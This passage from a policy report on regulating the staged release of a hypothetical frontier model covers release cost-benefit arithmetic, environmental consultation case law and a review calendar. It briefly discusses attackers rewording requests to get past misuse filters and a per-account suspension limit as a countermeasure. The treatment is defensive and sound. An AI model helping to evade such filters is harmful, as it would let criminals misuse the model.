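The developer knows more about p because it has the test results, so outsiders have a better chance of correcting its estimate of d, the probability that stage one reveals a flaw. Suppose stage one reveals 80 per cent of the flaws that cause accidents but only 10 per cent of those that criminals exploit. If the two kinds are equally likely, d is 0.45 and staging is still worthwhile. If three out of four flaws are of the criminal kind, d falls to 0.275, just below the level at which staging is worthwhile. A security researcher who explained this could also propose having professional attackers test the model during stage one, which would raise d without lengthening the stage.

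D depends on whose costs count. If customers turn to a competitor during the delay, the developer loses the sales, but the customers still get an assistant. Suppose such sales make up 15 of the 20 units. D is then about 5 for society as a whole, and staging is ahead by 8 even when d is only 0.2. For the developer, D is still 20 and the result is −7. Both calculations are correct, so a plan that reports only the total for D leaves out the main issue, which is whose costs to count.

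H is usually larger when nobody can undo the release, so staging is most valuable before the developer publishes the weights. For an easily reversible release, a short first stage may be enough, or staging may be unnecessary.

The inputs also affect each other. A longer first stage reveals more, which raises d, but it also raises D. If doubling its length doubled D to 40, the longer stage would do better than the original only if d rose from 0.6 to more than 0.82. The regulator could ask for this calculation for several stage lengths, so that commenters could argue about a particular number of days.

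### The argument that rivals will release anyway

Developers can reasonably argue that if a competitor is about to release a similar model, holding back Model M will prevent little harm, and customers and defenders will get their tools elsewhere. Competitors tend to catch up, as Anthropic expected them to with Mythos Preview.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it changes only the baseline, and the developer still has to compare the options. The no-release option now means a world with the competitor's model but without Model M, and the developer should measure every option against that world. This reduces both the benefits and the harms of releasing Model M. Suppose the competitor's model would cause 90 per cent of all the harms and benefits anyway. H, h, B and D then fall to a tenth of their original values, and with d at 0.6 the advantage of staging falls from 29 to 2.9, so staging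 is still better. If the developer reduces only H, to 100, the result is −25, and immediate release appears much better. This mistake is tempting because the competitor's model does not make Model M any less valuable to the developer.

The four amounts would not shrink equally. If Model M has a flaw that the competitor's model lacks, releasing Model M adds the whole harm from that flaw, however many similar assistants are already on sale. If the competitor is careless, a safer Model M might draw customers away from a more dangerous product. This is the best version of the developer's argument, and it may hold for honest customers, but not for criminals, who will go on using whichever model has the weakest filters.

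Saying that a competitor will release similar tools anyway also leaves out when. If the competitor is nine months behind, a nine-month delay gives software owners that time to repair flaws before such tools become common. Competitors may also be rushing partly because of each other. Three developers could each truthfully say that waiting alone would achieve little, even if a delay by all three would achieve a lot. A regulator with authority over all three could include a joint delay among the alternatives it compares, although it could do nothing about a fourth developer abroad.

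Courts have dealt with a similar argument about coal. The US Bureau of Land Management approved four leases in Wyoming, reasoning that if it refused, other mines would supply the same amount of coal and emissions would not change. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected this reasoning because the bureau had no evidence that other mines would replace all the coal, and a smaller supply would normally raise the price and reduce the amount power stations burned. Courts may be more lenient since the Supreme Court told them in 2025 to defer to agencies. Replacement could also be more complete for software, because a competitor can serve extra customers far more easily than a mine can dig extra coal.

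The same demand for evidence would still be reasonable for AI. A developer that bases its case on competitors' expected releases should name the model it expects, the likely date and the safeguards, and estimate how much of the harm and benefit would occur without its own release. The developer may know little about its competitors' plans, but if developers have to give the regulator their release dates in confidence for the joint study of shared effects, the regulator can check the claim without publishing anyone's schedule.

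## Consultation: timing, information and the duty to answer

Outsiders who find a mistake in the developer's comparison can affect the release only if the regulator is still free to choose another option. In the alternatives stage of a review, the regulator compares options before adopting one. A regulator that commits to an option before the review begins is guilty of predetermination, and people who comment after that are responding to a decision already made. Courts and treaty bodies have dealt with this problem for decades, in disputes over nuclear power, council tax and whaling.

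### The Aarhus Convention and the Borssele reactor

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information and participation, binds the EU, the UK and most other European countries, but not the United States. Its Article 6(4) requires "early public participation, when all options are open". A committee hears complaints that a country has broken the treaty. It can recommend changes but cannot cancel a permit.

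One complaint, from Greenpeace, concerned the Borssele nuclear power station in the Netherlands. The station opened in 1973 with an unlimited licence and a safety report that assumed 40 years of operation. The Dutch government tried several times to close it early but failed. In 2006, it signed an agreement that let the operator run the station until the end of 2033 and promised compensation if the government closed it sooner for reasons other than safety. A 2010 law fixed that date. The government did not ask the general public about the longer lifetime until October 2012, when it gave people six weeks to comment. In March 2013, the minister approved the extension and told commenters several times that the shutdown date was already settled.

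The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's *Findings and recommendations with regard to communication ACCC/C/2014/104* (2019) concluded that the Netherlands had broken Article 6(4). Officials could still have refused the extension on safety grounds, but the power to refuse on that ground alone did not leave all options open. The committee did not count the comments parliament had invited from selected stakeholders before the 2010 law, because a closed group is not the public. It also held that the 2012 consultation came too late to repair the omission.

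The remedy was mild. The committee recommended that the Netherlands provide proper participation when it next changes how long a nuclear activity may last, and it left the 2033 date in place. It even praised how clearly the minister had grouped and answered the comments, so an authority can evidently answer comments well even when it made the decision nearly seven years earlier.

European Environmental Bureau (2026), a digest by a federation of environmental groups, collects the committee's other findings. An authority may promote a preferred option, but people must be able to challenge it and propose alternatives, and the authority must consider those alternatives and give reasons if it rejects them. In a Lithuanian case, officials named a decree after an "overhead power line" and described only that kind of line in the public notice. An underground line was still legally possible, but the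 committee found that people would think the choice had already been made. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it called its consultation "General availability of Model M".

### Gunning, Moseley and Greenpeace

British judges have developed similar rules without a treaty. In 1985, a judge quashed the decision of Brent council in London to close two schools, because it had not consulted the parents properly. He accepted four requirements, now known as the Gunning principles after the case:

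- The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
- It must allow adequate time.
- It must conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in a case about another London council, Haringey. In 2013, central government cut its funding for council tax relief by about 10 per cent and left each council to design its own scheme. Haringey decided that claimants of working age should bear the whole shortfall. It delivered a questionnaire by hand to the 36,000 households that received relief and asked how to share out the loss. Haringey did not mention that it could instead raise council tax, cut services or draw on its reserves of £76.8 million. About 58 per cent of English councils had found at least part of the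 money in these ways.

The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014) held Haringey's consultation unlawful. Lord Wilson relied on fairness to some of the borough's poorest residents. Lord Reed relied on the statute's purpose, which was to let the public take part. Ordinary people could not do so meaningfully without some idea of how else the council might cover the lost funding. The council did not need to discuss the alternatives in detail, and Birmingham's council had described them in a few lines. The court granted the claimant a declaration that the consultation was unlawful but refused to order a new one, because the scheme would have been running for two years by the time a new consultation could affect it.

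Partly because of residents' responses, Haringey council exempted disabled people from the cut, as it had already exempted pensioners. The consultation changed which claimants would pay, but not whether claimants should pay at all, because Haringey had left that question out.

*Moseley* doesn't oblige every authority to describe the options it rejected. Lord Wilson said that fairness "sometimes" requires it, which Clayton (2015), in *Fairness, Consultation, and the Supreme Court*, calls somewhat delphic. Local Government Lawyer's *There is no alternative* reports that shortly before the judgment, in a dispute between the aluminium company Rusal and the London Metal Exchange, the Court of Appeal had held that leaving out alternatives makes a consultation unfair only in exceptional cases. A law on AI releases should therefore state the duty to describe rejected options explicitly. Otherwise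 a developer could argue that its release was not one of the exceptional cases.

The other leading British case, *Greenpeace Ltd v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*, was about missing information. *Power hungry*, by Thornton and Edwards, recounts that in 2003 the government did not support new nuclear power stations and promised "the fullest public consultation" before any change in that policy. The government announced its support for new stations in July 2006, and in February 2007 Mr Justice Sullivan ruled that it had broken the promise. Key information on the cost of the stations and the disposal of their waste had become available only after the consultation, according to World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'*. Greenpeace had to meet a strict test, showing that something had gone "clearly and radically wrong".

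Accounts of the remedy differ. Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007) describes it as a declaration, while Chemistry World's *Will Britain ever build another nuclear power station?* describes it as an order quashing the decision. Either way, the minister had to start a new consultation, as The Independent's *PM's nuclear power consultation was a sham, court rules* reported. The government held it later that year and backed new nuclear stations again in January 2008.

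For a frontier model, test results are the equivalent of cost and waste in this case. If the outside laboratory reports on Model M's filters a week after the comment period closes, nobody will have had a chance to comment on the main evidence for the second gate.

### A contract signed before the assessment

The best-known US ruling on an agency that committed itself too early is the Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000). The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, had stopped whaling in the 1920s and wanted to resume after gray whales came off the endangered list in 1994. In March 1996, the federal ocean agency NOAA signed a contract with the tribe, promising to ask the International Whaling Commission for a quota. NOAA began an environmental assessment only in 1997, after opponents of the hunt had complained, and published a draft within 28 days. It signed a second contract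 with the tribe four days before issuing the final assessment, which found that the hunt would have no significant impact.

The appeals court ruled two to one that NOAA had passed the "point of commitment" when it signed the first contract. NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the result of the assessment but had not. The court ordered the government to set the finding aside, suspend the agreement and prepare a new assessment. If the new assessment was also challenged in court, the agencies would have to prove that they had carried it out objectively.

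Judge Kleinfeld, who dissented, pointed out that an agency always knows what it wants before it assesses anything, and that his colleagues had identified no error in the assessment. If courts punish written signs of a preference, he argued, officials will stop putting their preferences in writing. He also thought NOAA had remained free to decide, because the tribe could not hunt until the agency issued regulations. The majority agreed that an agency may favour an option but disagreed with him about the contract. The majority's view of the contract seems better, because breaking a signed promise to a tribe would have been difficult even if NOAA was legally free to do it.

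NOAA's second assessment again found no significant impact. The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, decided in *Anderson v. Evans* that substantial questions remained, and the tribe still could not resume its hunt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* (2002). The litigation had not changed NOAA's conclusion, but it had kept the decision open for more than two years.

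### When the developer has already trained the model

These rules bind the authority that decides. Model M's developer, like a company applying for planning permission, may favour its own plan. Kleinfeld's worry about hidden preferences is a good reason to have the developer mark its preferred option in the documents. The regulator must remain uncommitted until the review is over, so it should not, for example, agree a launch date with the developer or promise early access to a hospital network.

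A developer can still make a refusal harder by signing contracts with customers before the decision. If all 50 organisations in stage 1 have paid for access from day 1, a refusal would anger them, and the regulator would have to consider that as well as the evidence. *Metcalf* suggests an easy remedy, which is to have every such contract take effect only if the regulator approves that stage, and only on the terms it approves.

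Training costs make it harder to decide when to consult. In a Slovak case, the Aarhus committee found that public participation after a nuclear station has been built is too late for questions about its technology, because political and commercial pressure by then makes refusal unrealistic. A trained model is similar in this respect, so on a strict reading the public should be consulted before training begins. But a finished model leaves more choices open than a finished reactor does. The developer can restrict its users, filter its output, remove some of its abilities or keep it in-house. A review before stage 1 can therefore still address most questions about Model M's release, although it comes too late for the question of whether to build it.

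Staging also helps with the committee's rule for decisions made in several steps, under which each step can be limited to the choices that earlier steps left open, provided the public could take part in those earlier steps. The review at the second gate therefore need not reopen the whole plan if people could comment on all three of Model M's stages before stage 1. Without that earlier opportunity, consultation at the second gate would not make up for the omission, however extensive it was.

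### The duty to answer

A right to comment has little effect if officials can ignore the comments. Article 6(8) of the Aarhus Convention requires the authority to take "due account" of the outcome of participation. According to the European Environmental Bureau's digest, this means the authority must seriously consider all comments and explain in the decision how it dealt with them. It need not accept any particular comment, and nobody has a veto. It may group similar comments in a table. If it accepts a comment, it must explain what changed in the decision, and if it accepts only part of one, it must explain why it left out the rest.

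The authority has to answer the comments itself. In the Lithuanian power line case, the developer's consultant had prepared the replies, and the committee held this incompatible with the treaty. Officials must also receive the full text of the comments, not just a summary. The public has to be able to see the reasons, so private letters to the people who commented are not enough.

For Model M, suppose a security researcher objects that an attacker who tries 20 wordings has, as calculated earlier, a 64 per cent chance of getting past filters that stop 95 per cent of harmful requests. A reply such as "the regulator has noted concerns about filter performance" would be useless. A proper answer could read: "We accept this objection in part. The pass mark stays at 95 per cent because the laboratory cannot reliably measure a higher one with its present test set. The developer must now suspend any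 account after five blocked requests." With five attempts instead of 20, the attacker's chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Because this answer is specific, the researcher can challenge it, and might reply that the rule also needs an identity check to stop attackers getting round the limit by opening new accounts.

US environmental law used to contain a similar duty. Under the Council on Environmental Quality's old regulations, an agency had to publish a draft of each full impact statement, allow at least 45 days for comments and respond to them in the final version. It could respond by changing the project, studying another alternative, correcting its facts or explaining why a comment called for none of these. The council withdrew the regulations in April 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Many agencies replaced their own procedures at the end of June 2025 and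 put much of the new text in handbooks, which are easier to change than regulations. Several, including the Interior Department, now let officials decide whether to publish a draft for comment.

The National Environmental Policy Act itself still requires the notice that opens a full review to request comments. The one guaranteed chance to comment therefore comes while the options are open but before the agency has produced any analysis. By the Gunning principles, the timing is good but the information is poor. A law on AI releases should guarantee an early round of comment on the purpose and the list of effects, and another on the options once there is evidence about them.

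### Thirty days and seven weeks

The EU Environmental Impact Assessment Directive gives the public at least 30 days to comment on a developer's report. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many tests into one capability index, found in 2026 that a model led its index for a median of about seven weeks. A 30-day consultation would take up about 60 per cent of that time, before officials had answered any comments.

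Cutting the comment period to a week to save time would be a mistake. The Aarhus committee has rejected ten working days for a large landfill, and again for a Portuguese project with 1,776 files of technical documents. It found 20 days unreasonable in a Spanish case because they included public holidays. In one Lithuanian case, it treated 20 working days as the minimum, ten before a hearing and ten after it. Even the EU's minimum of 30 calendar days leaves hardly any slack, since it contains only 20 to 22 weekdays.

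The seven-week figure is a fairly good measure of a developer's commercial interest in speed, but it doesn't show how long a model remains useful. A model that loses first place still has customers, and it is no less useful to a criminal than it was the day before. If every developer with a comparable model had to go through the same review, each would lose less business from the delay, because its competitors would be waiting too.

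The best way to save time is to begin consultation before the model is finished. Czech officials consulted the public about a nuclear power station while several reactor designs were still possible, and assessed an "envelope" of effects meant to cover all of them. The Aarhus committee accepted this on condition that the public, including people in Germany, could take part again when officials considered the exact design. Model M's developer could likewise publish its plan during training, with upper limits on the abilities it expects the model to have. If the finished model was better at writing attacks than those limits allowed, the regulator would reopen the comment period.

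### Evidence that the public cannot see

The US government has kept its whole review framework secret, but a public review needs to withhold much less. The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (2007) considered that exempting impact studies from disclosure as a general rule would breach the treaty. An authority has to justify secrecy document by document. De Mooy's compromise for frontier AI sets a similar limit on secrecy.

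A regulator could arrange the evidence on Model M in three parts.

1. **A public summary**, long enough for an intelligent response. It would give the options, the numerical gates, the kinds of organisation in stage 1, the results of each group of tests and the main uncertainties. The regulator should publish it on its own website, because the Aarhus committee has faulted a country for leaving an impact report only on the developer's.
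2. **A fuller file for vetted reviewers.** Perhaps a dozen people from outside the company and the government would read the test questions, the failures and the details of unrepaired flaws in a secure room. They might include an academic security researcher, a hospital's security chief and a technical expert from a consumer group. They would then publish a short opinion on whether the summary is fair and whether the tests measure what the gates require.
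3. **A list of everything withheld**, with the title, length and date of each document, the reason for secrecy and the date on which the regulator will reconsider it. US courts require a similar list, called a Vaughn index, when an agency refuses a request for its records.

An entry in the list might read: "The test set for misuse filters contains 400 requests. The laboratory is withholding it because developers could train on it, and will release it when the set is retired. Three outside reviewers have read it." A commenter who hasn't seen the test can still object that 400 requests are too few, or that none of the three reviewers knows anything about fraud.

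The vetted reviewers are the weak part of the arrangement. They may hesitate to criticise if they hope to be invited to the next review, and the public cannot check what they say about the material that is withheld. Fixed terms and a right to publish dissenting opinions would help. Developers will try to class embarrassing results as trade secrets, so the regulator should decide what to withhold. De Mooy proposes that an authority that fails to report on its reviews should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and the same rule would suit a regulator that fails to publish its list.

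### Who takes part

Open comment brings in people and problems that nobody had thought of, and it costs little to run, but few people respond. Haringey delivered its questionnaire to 36,000 households, many of which stood to lose money, and also put it online for all residents. It received 1,251 completed questionnaires, about one for every 29 households on the delivery list. Even fewer people would read a software deployment plan, and most of those who did would be researchers, competitors, campaigners and enthusiastic customers.

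A citizen panel chosen by lot reaches people who would never send in a comment. The organisers usually adjust the draw so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex, region and education, and they pay members for their time. Such a panel is suited to questions of value, such as how long a delay is worth accepting to halve a risk, or whether the developer's lost sales should count as a cost. It is poorly suited to technical tasks such as finding flaws in a filter. Panels also take time. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members chosen at random, spent five weekends over about five months on abortion law. To save time, a regulator could keep one panel for a year, train it once, and call it together for a weekend when a release raises a new question of value. The panel's conclusions would depend heavily on who writes its briefings.

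Funded expert intervenors are outside groups that are paid to examine a proposal and argue about it. California's utilities regulator reimburses consumer groups for their costs if they made a substantial contribution to a decision, and Canada's impact assessment agency gives participants grants during the review. Advance payment suits AI better, because a small organisation can't wait months for reimbursement. A university team could use a grant to hire professional attackers to test Model M's filters, and to challenge the developer's estimate of how many flaws stage 1 will reveal. But such experts are few, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. The money should come from a fee on developers, which the Aarhus committee allows, and the regulator should choose the recipients.

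The three methods suit different questions, so none should replace another. Neither a panel of 99 people nor three funded laboratories would satisfy a rule like Article 6, because the Aarhus committee does not accept closed groups as a substitute for the public. For Model M, a reasonable combination is open comment on everything, two or three funded studies of the tests and gates, and a panel only if the choice between options depends on a value judgement.

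### Comments written by AI

In 2019, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments. In a later test, people did no better than chance at telling them from human ones. Models in 2026 write far better than GPT-2 and can vary the argument as well as the wording.

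No detector is reliable enough to enforce a ban on machine-written comments. A ban would also exclude people who have a good point but may need an AI assistant to make it, because they write poor English or have never read a technical plan. The Aarhus committee has also held that authorities may not restrict comments to "reasoned" ones or give some people's comments less weight.

It is better to require the regulator to answer each argument once, so that further copies add nothing, whoever wrote them. This works as long as officials treat the consultation as a search for arguments and not as a vote, which can be hard when a minister hears that 90 per cent of the comments were hostile. (Studies of mass comment campaigns are discussed with the evidence from rulemaking.) If the regulator wants to know how many people hold a view, it should commission a survey. It needs to check identities only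 when a comment depends on who wrote it, for example when someone claims to run one of the 50 organisations.

Thousands of distinct arguments are harder to handle than thousands of copies of the same one. At ten minutes each, 20,000 comments would take one official 3,333 hours, or about 83 working weeks. A competitor could submit thousands of plausible technical objections just to delay Model M. The regulator will have to use software to sort the comments into groups, but under the Aarhus rules the deciding officials could not be given only a machine's summary. They could read several comments from each group and every comment that fits in none, because unusual comments are the most likely to contain something new. The regulator should not use Model M or any other model from the same developer for the sorting.

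The duty to answer also needs a limit. A point deserves its own written answer if it could change an option, a safeguard or a gate, assuming it is true. The regulator can answer the other points in groups, and publish all the comments so that anyone can check whether it missed a main point.

### A calendar for Model M

As in the original plan, stage 1 opens on day 1 in the calendar below, but the regulator rather than the developer now decides whether each gate is open.

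| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 84 days before stage 1 | The developer files its plan. The regulator publishes it with a draft purpose and list of effects, and takes comments for 21 days |
| 63 to 57 days before | The regulator settles the purpose and the list, and names the options it will compare |
| 56 days before | The regulator publishes the options, the public summary and the list of withheld documents, and takes comments for 30 days. It has not yet adopted a preferred option |
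| 40 days before | The regulator holds an evening hearing and puts the recording online. The outside laboratory's results must be public by now |
| 27 days before | Comments close |
| 26 to 8 days before | Officials read the comments, hear the vetted reviewers and write their answers |
| 7 days before | The regulator adopts an option and publishes its reasons, with an answer to each main point |
| Day 1 | Stage 1 opens, if the decision allows it |
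| Day 21 | The developer publishes its evidence for the second gate, and the regulator takes comments for 14 days |
| Day 31 | The developer adds the final figures from the planned 30 days |
| Day 44 | The regulator answers the comments and decides whether the gate is open |
| Day 45 | Stage 2 opens |
| Day 95 | The developer publishes its evidence for the third gate, and the regulator takes comments for 14 days |
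| Day 105 | The developer adds the final figures from the planned 60 days |
| Day 118 | The regulator answers and decides |
| Day 119 | Stage 3 opens |

The options paper would contain the developer's three-stage plan, clearly marked as the developer's choice, and at least four alternatives: a first stage of 120 days; the reduced version for the public and the full model for vetted security teams; release to vetted users only; and no release. If important test results arrived after the hearing, the comment period would run for another 14 days from their publication.

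The reviews at the gates allow only ten working days for comments. That would be too short for a first look at the plan, but by then people have had it for months, and the main question is whether the developer has met the published conditions. The first users keep their access while the regulator decides, so software repairs continue. If the evidence reveals a new kind of harm or the developer wants to change the plan, the regulator should return to the full 30 days for comments.

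The calendar moves general availability from day 91 to day 119, a delay of 28 days. The 84 days before stage 1 may add to this, depending on when the developer files its plan. If training ends 60 days before stage 1 and the developer would have spent 40 days on tests anyway, the review adds 20 days. The total delay is then 48 days, almost exactly the seven weeks that the median leader stays at the top of Epoch's index. If the developer files only after the model is finished and tested, the full 84 days are added to the 28, for a delay of 112 days.

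The formula for staging gives an estimate of whether this is worthwhile. Assume that the original 90 days of delay cause the loss of 20 units, and that each further day adds the same amount as each of those days. Another 48 days then add about 10.7 units. To offset that, the comments would have to raise the chance of catching a serious flaw in stage 1 from 60 to about 72 per cent. Even 500 comments that repeat newspaper reports would not achieve this, but one good comment about testing by professional attackers could. The estimate ignores flaws that commenters find before stage 1, and comments that make a flaw less harmful without revealing it.

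### Who decides, and what could stop the release

The calendar assumes that a regulator has the legal power to refuse a stage, but no current regime provides that power for routine releases. In a French case, the Aarhus committee held that an authority must be free to refuse an application in practice as well as in law, and that a power it never or hardly ever uses is not enough. The regulator for Model M would need the power to approve a stage, attach conditions, choose one of the other options, postpone the decision for a stated time, or refuse.

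The law also has to settle what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. De Mooy would normally let the release go ahead, which protects developers from endless delay. But Portugal had a rule that automatically approved revised impact documents if the public got more than ten working days to comment on them, and the committee found that the rule broke the treaty. A default in favour of release puts similar pressure on officials, because every day they give the public to comment leaves them less time to decide before the release goes ahead without them. For a staged release, the safer default is that the current stage continues and the next one does not open. The developer could then ask a tribunal to order a decision within a week.

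Courts as they work now would be too slow to help anyone else. Greenpeace got its ruling seven months after the government's announcement, Moseley waited almost two years after the consultation closed, and the opponents of the whale hunt waited more than two and a half years. The Borssele finding came five and a half years after the minister's decision. Model M would have been released to everyone in far less time than any of these cases took. The same tribunal should therefore hear urgent complaints about procedure in the seven days between the decision and stage 1, and be able to delay stage 1 until the regulator has corrected the fault.

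Under these rules, four things could stop Model M: a refusal or a different choice by the regulator, a gate that the evidence does not support, an order from the tribunal, or a serious incident. A single comment could stop it by showing the regulator that a gate was unsafe, but hostile comments could not stop it through numbers alone. A regulator could follow this calendar exactly and still approve every plan, so it should also publish every year how many plans it has refused or changed, and which of those changes began with a comment.

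## How to tell influence from legitimation

To report which changes began with a comment, a regulator needs to measure how much a plan changed and find out why. Finding out why is harder, because a change that follows a comment may have had another cause. The consultation may also have produced only legitimation, meaning that it made the decision more acceptable without changing it. One review can both influence a plan and legitimate it, for example by adding a safeguard and winning acceptance for the rest.

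### The outcome scale

The outcome scale is specific to this report and is not an established measure. It scores the largest change between the plan as it stood when consultation opened and the final decision.

| Score | What changed | Example for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Stage 1 opens on the terms the developer filed |
| 1 | Wording or added analysis | The regulator adds a page about attackers who reword their requests, but keeps every rule |
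| 2 | Safeguards added | The developer must suspend any account after five blocked requests |
| 3 | A stage or gate altered | Stage 1 lasts 60 days instead of 30 |
| 4 | Another option chosen, or the plan withdrawn | The public gets the reduced version, and only vetted security teams get the full model |

Haringey council's exemption for disabled people would score about 2, since it protected one group and left the main choice alone.

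The scores rank changes by size, so averaging them makes no sense. Suspending accounts (2) may well prevent more harm than adding one day to stage 1 (3). A high score also doesn't mean a better decision. If impatient customers persuaded the regulator to cut stage 1 to ten days, that would also score 3. A 0 is the right result when the plan was sound and nobody found a fault in it. Fifty zeros in a row would be more suspicious, because at least one of 50 developers has probably made a mistake worth correcting.

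Researchers have used broader definitions of impact. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and Van der Does, 2020) reviews the literature on citizen panels and finds three definitions: whether decisions match the panel's proposals, whether policymakers considered the proposals, and whether the panel led to structural change. The outcome scale gives no credit for a match alone, because the plan may have matched the commenters' views from the start. It would also miss structural change, such as a regulator reforming all its later reviews after one bad experience.

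### Four tests for attributing a change

The score shows how much a plan changed, not who changed it. To count as influence, a change should pass four tests.

1. Commenters asked for it. The request has to be fairly specific, since "be more careful" fits almost any change.
2. The developer or the regulator had not already planned it. Launch calendars, board papers and early drafts are better evidence of this than anything people say afterwards.
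3. The record gives the commenters' reason. This is only moderate evidence, because officials can quote a comment to justify what they meant to do anyway.
4. No court, other regulator, incident or rival explains it better.

A change that fails the first or second test is not influence. If it fails only the third, influence is unproven, since officials sometimes adopt an idea without recording its source.

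*Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) used a similar method on climate assemblies, citizen panels that advise governments on climate policy. The study compared each recommendation with existing policy, then used process tracing to look for an effect on decisions. This means reconstructing a decision step by step and working out what evidence each possible explanation would have left behind.

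### An ambiguous change to Model M

Suppose a hospital's security chief submits a comment 45 days before stage 1. Her hospital needs about 50 days to install a repair, so a 30-day first stage will end while most hospitals are still exposed. She asks for 60 days. A week later, a rival developer postpones its model by two months. The next day, Model M's developer writes its first internal draft to include a 60-day stage. The regulator approves the 60 days and cites her figure.

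The change rates a 3 on the scale. It passes the first test because the commenter asked for exactly this change. It passes the second because the developer had already scheduled stage 2 for day 31, according to the launch calendar the regulator obtained when the developer filed the plan. It passes the third because the decision gives the same reason she gave. The fourth test is hard to judge because the developer faced no competition from the rival for two months and could wait without losing much. The date of the draft also seems to count against the theory that her comment made the difference.

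Three explanations are possible: the comment alone caused the change, the rival's delay alone caused it, or both were needed. The table gives invented estimates of how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

| Explanation | The decision cites her figure | The draft follows the rival's delay by a day | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment alone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Rival's delay alone | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
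| Both needed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

If the three explanations were equally likely beforehand, and the two pieces of evidence are independent under each, the probability of each explanation is its product divided by the sum of the products, 0.68. The comment was necessary in the first and last rows, so the probability that it mattered is (0.08 + 0.48) ÷ 0.68, or about 82 per cent. The change therefore counts as influence, though the rival's delay probably made it possible.

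The 0.2 may be too low, because the regulator has to answer the comment in any case and might well cite her figure even if it had no effect. If the estimate is raised to 0.5, the chance that the comment mattered falls to about 65 per cent. If several other developers facing the same rival also lengthened their first stages without a comment from any hospital, the rival's delay would become the better explanation.

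### Three ways to misjudge influence

Influence is easy to understate when a developer improves its plan because it expects a review. For example, Model M's developer might first intend to publish the weights, then drop the idea before filing because it expects hundreds of researchers to object. The filed plan then goes through unchanged and scores 0, even though expecting the review had already changed the release as much as a 4 would. This anticipatory influence can't be seen in the comments. It also occurs in climate policy. According to Pfeffer, elected officials often hesitate to propose new measures because they expect a backlash.

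Developers may change a plan before filing it because they expect public review. Researchers can look for such changes by comparing early drafts with the filed plan, or plans from before and after a review law took effect. They can also compare developers just above the threshold for review with those just below it, though the two groups may differ in other ways. A company's claim that it improved its plan in advance is hard to disprove, so it should count only if there is a dated draft of the old plan and a document that gives the expected review as the reason for the change.

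Comments can appear to change plans when they don't, because contested plans attract comments and also tend to change for other reasons, such as bad press or nervous investors. Suppose there are 100 plans, half of them contested. Contested plans change 60 per cent of the time and quiet ones 20 per cent, whatever the public writes. Of the 50 contested plans, 40 receive many comments, compared with 10 of the quiet ones. Of the 50 plans with many comments, 24 + 2 = 26 change, or 52 per cent. Of the 50 with few, 6 + 8 = 14 change, or 28 per cent. Comments appear to nearly double the chance of a change, although in this example they have no effect. Within the contested group, 60 per cent of plans change whether they received many comments or few.

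Real plans aren't labelled as contested or quiet, so researchers can correct for the difference only roughly. A regulator could do better by choosing at random which plans get a funded expert study or extra publicity, and checking whether those plans change more often than the others.

Counting accepted comments is the third mistake, and the one an authority is most likely to make in its own favour. Pfeffer examined 490 recommendations from six climate assemblies and found that 132 of them (27 per cent) roughly matched what the government was already doing. Without changing any policy, a government could have accepted those 132, rejected the rest and announced that it had adopted more than a quarter of the citizens' proposals. Counting also gives every comment equal weight. If Model M's regulator accepts 99 spelling corrections and rejects one objection to the filters, its acceptance rate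 is 99 per cent.

### How much power commenters have

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), the best-known classification of public participation, ranks it by how much power citizens have rather than by its results. It draws on American programmes for poor city neighbourhoods and describes eight rungs. The lowest two (manipulation and therapy) are not participation, because officials use them to win support or to "cure" the people who attend. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because people may hear, be heard and even sit on a committee, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens a real share in decisions.

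Arnstein called consultation a "window-dressing ritual" when it is all that officials offer. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, which an observer said was a little like asking who favours motherhood. The officials cited the meeting as an example of participation in planning.

Her example from Denver had a different result. Planners assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. After the consultation, the two sides agreed to replace the education programme with credit institutions. The residents were only on the fourth rung, but the result would score 4 on the outcome scale. They succeeded because the planners were willing to listen, and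 could have done little if the planners had refused. Conversely, citizens with a full veto may like a plan and approve it unchanged, which scores 0.

The review of Model M would be on the consultation rung, since the regulator decides. Unlike plain consultation, it includes a duty to answer and a right to complain to a tribunal. These give commenters some assurance that officials will consider their arguments, though no share in the decision.

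It isn't obvious that a review should aim for the top of Arnstein's ladder. Arnstein was writing about people with little say over their own neighbourhoods, and no group has a comparable claim to decide about a model that people use worldwide. The public also may not want citizen panels to have that much power. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal*, Bächtiger reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which people were very reluctant to give such panels real decision-making power. Support was higher among people who had taken part in a panel, and among those who distrusted politicians but trusted their fellow citizens.

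### Why being heard makes a decision acceptable

Legitimation works because people care about how a decision is made as well as what it is. MacCoun's *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) reviews three decades of research on this "fair process effect". Researchers have found it in courts, police stops, tax audits and workplaces, in many countries, and among people who lost their cases. The chance to tell one's story and respectful treatment matter especially.

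In 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether being heard still matters when it cannot affect the decision. They gave 179 students a task with a goal for how much work to do. Some students could give their views before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The researchers also gave the students relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none, which made nine groups of about 20.

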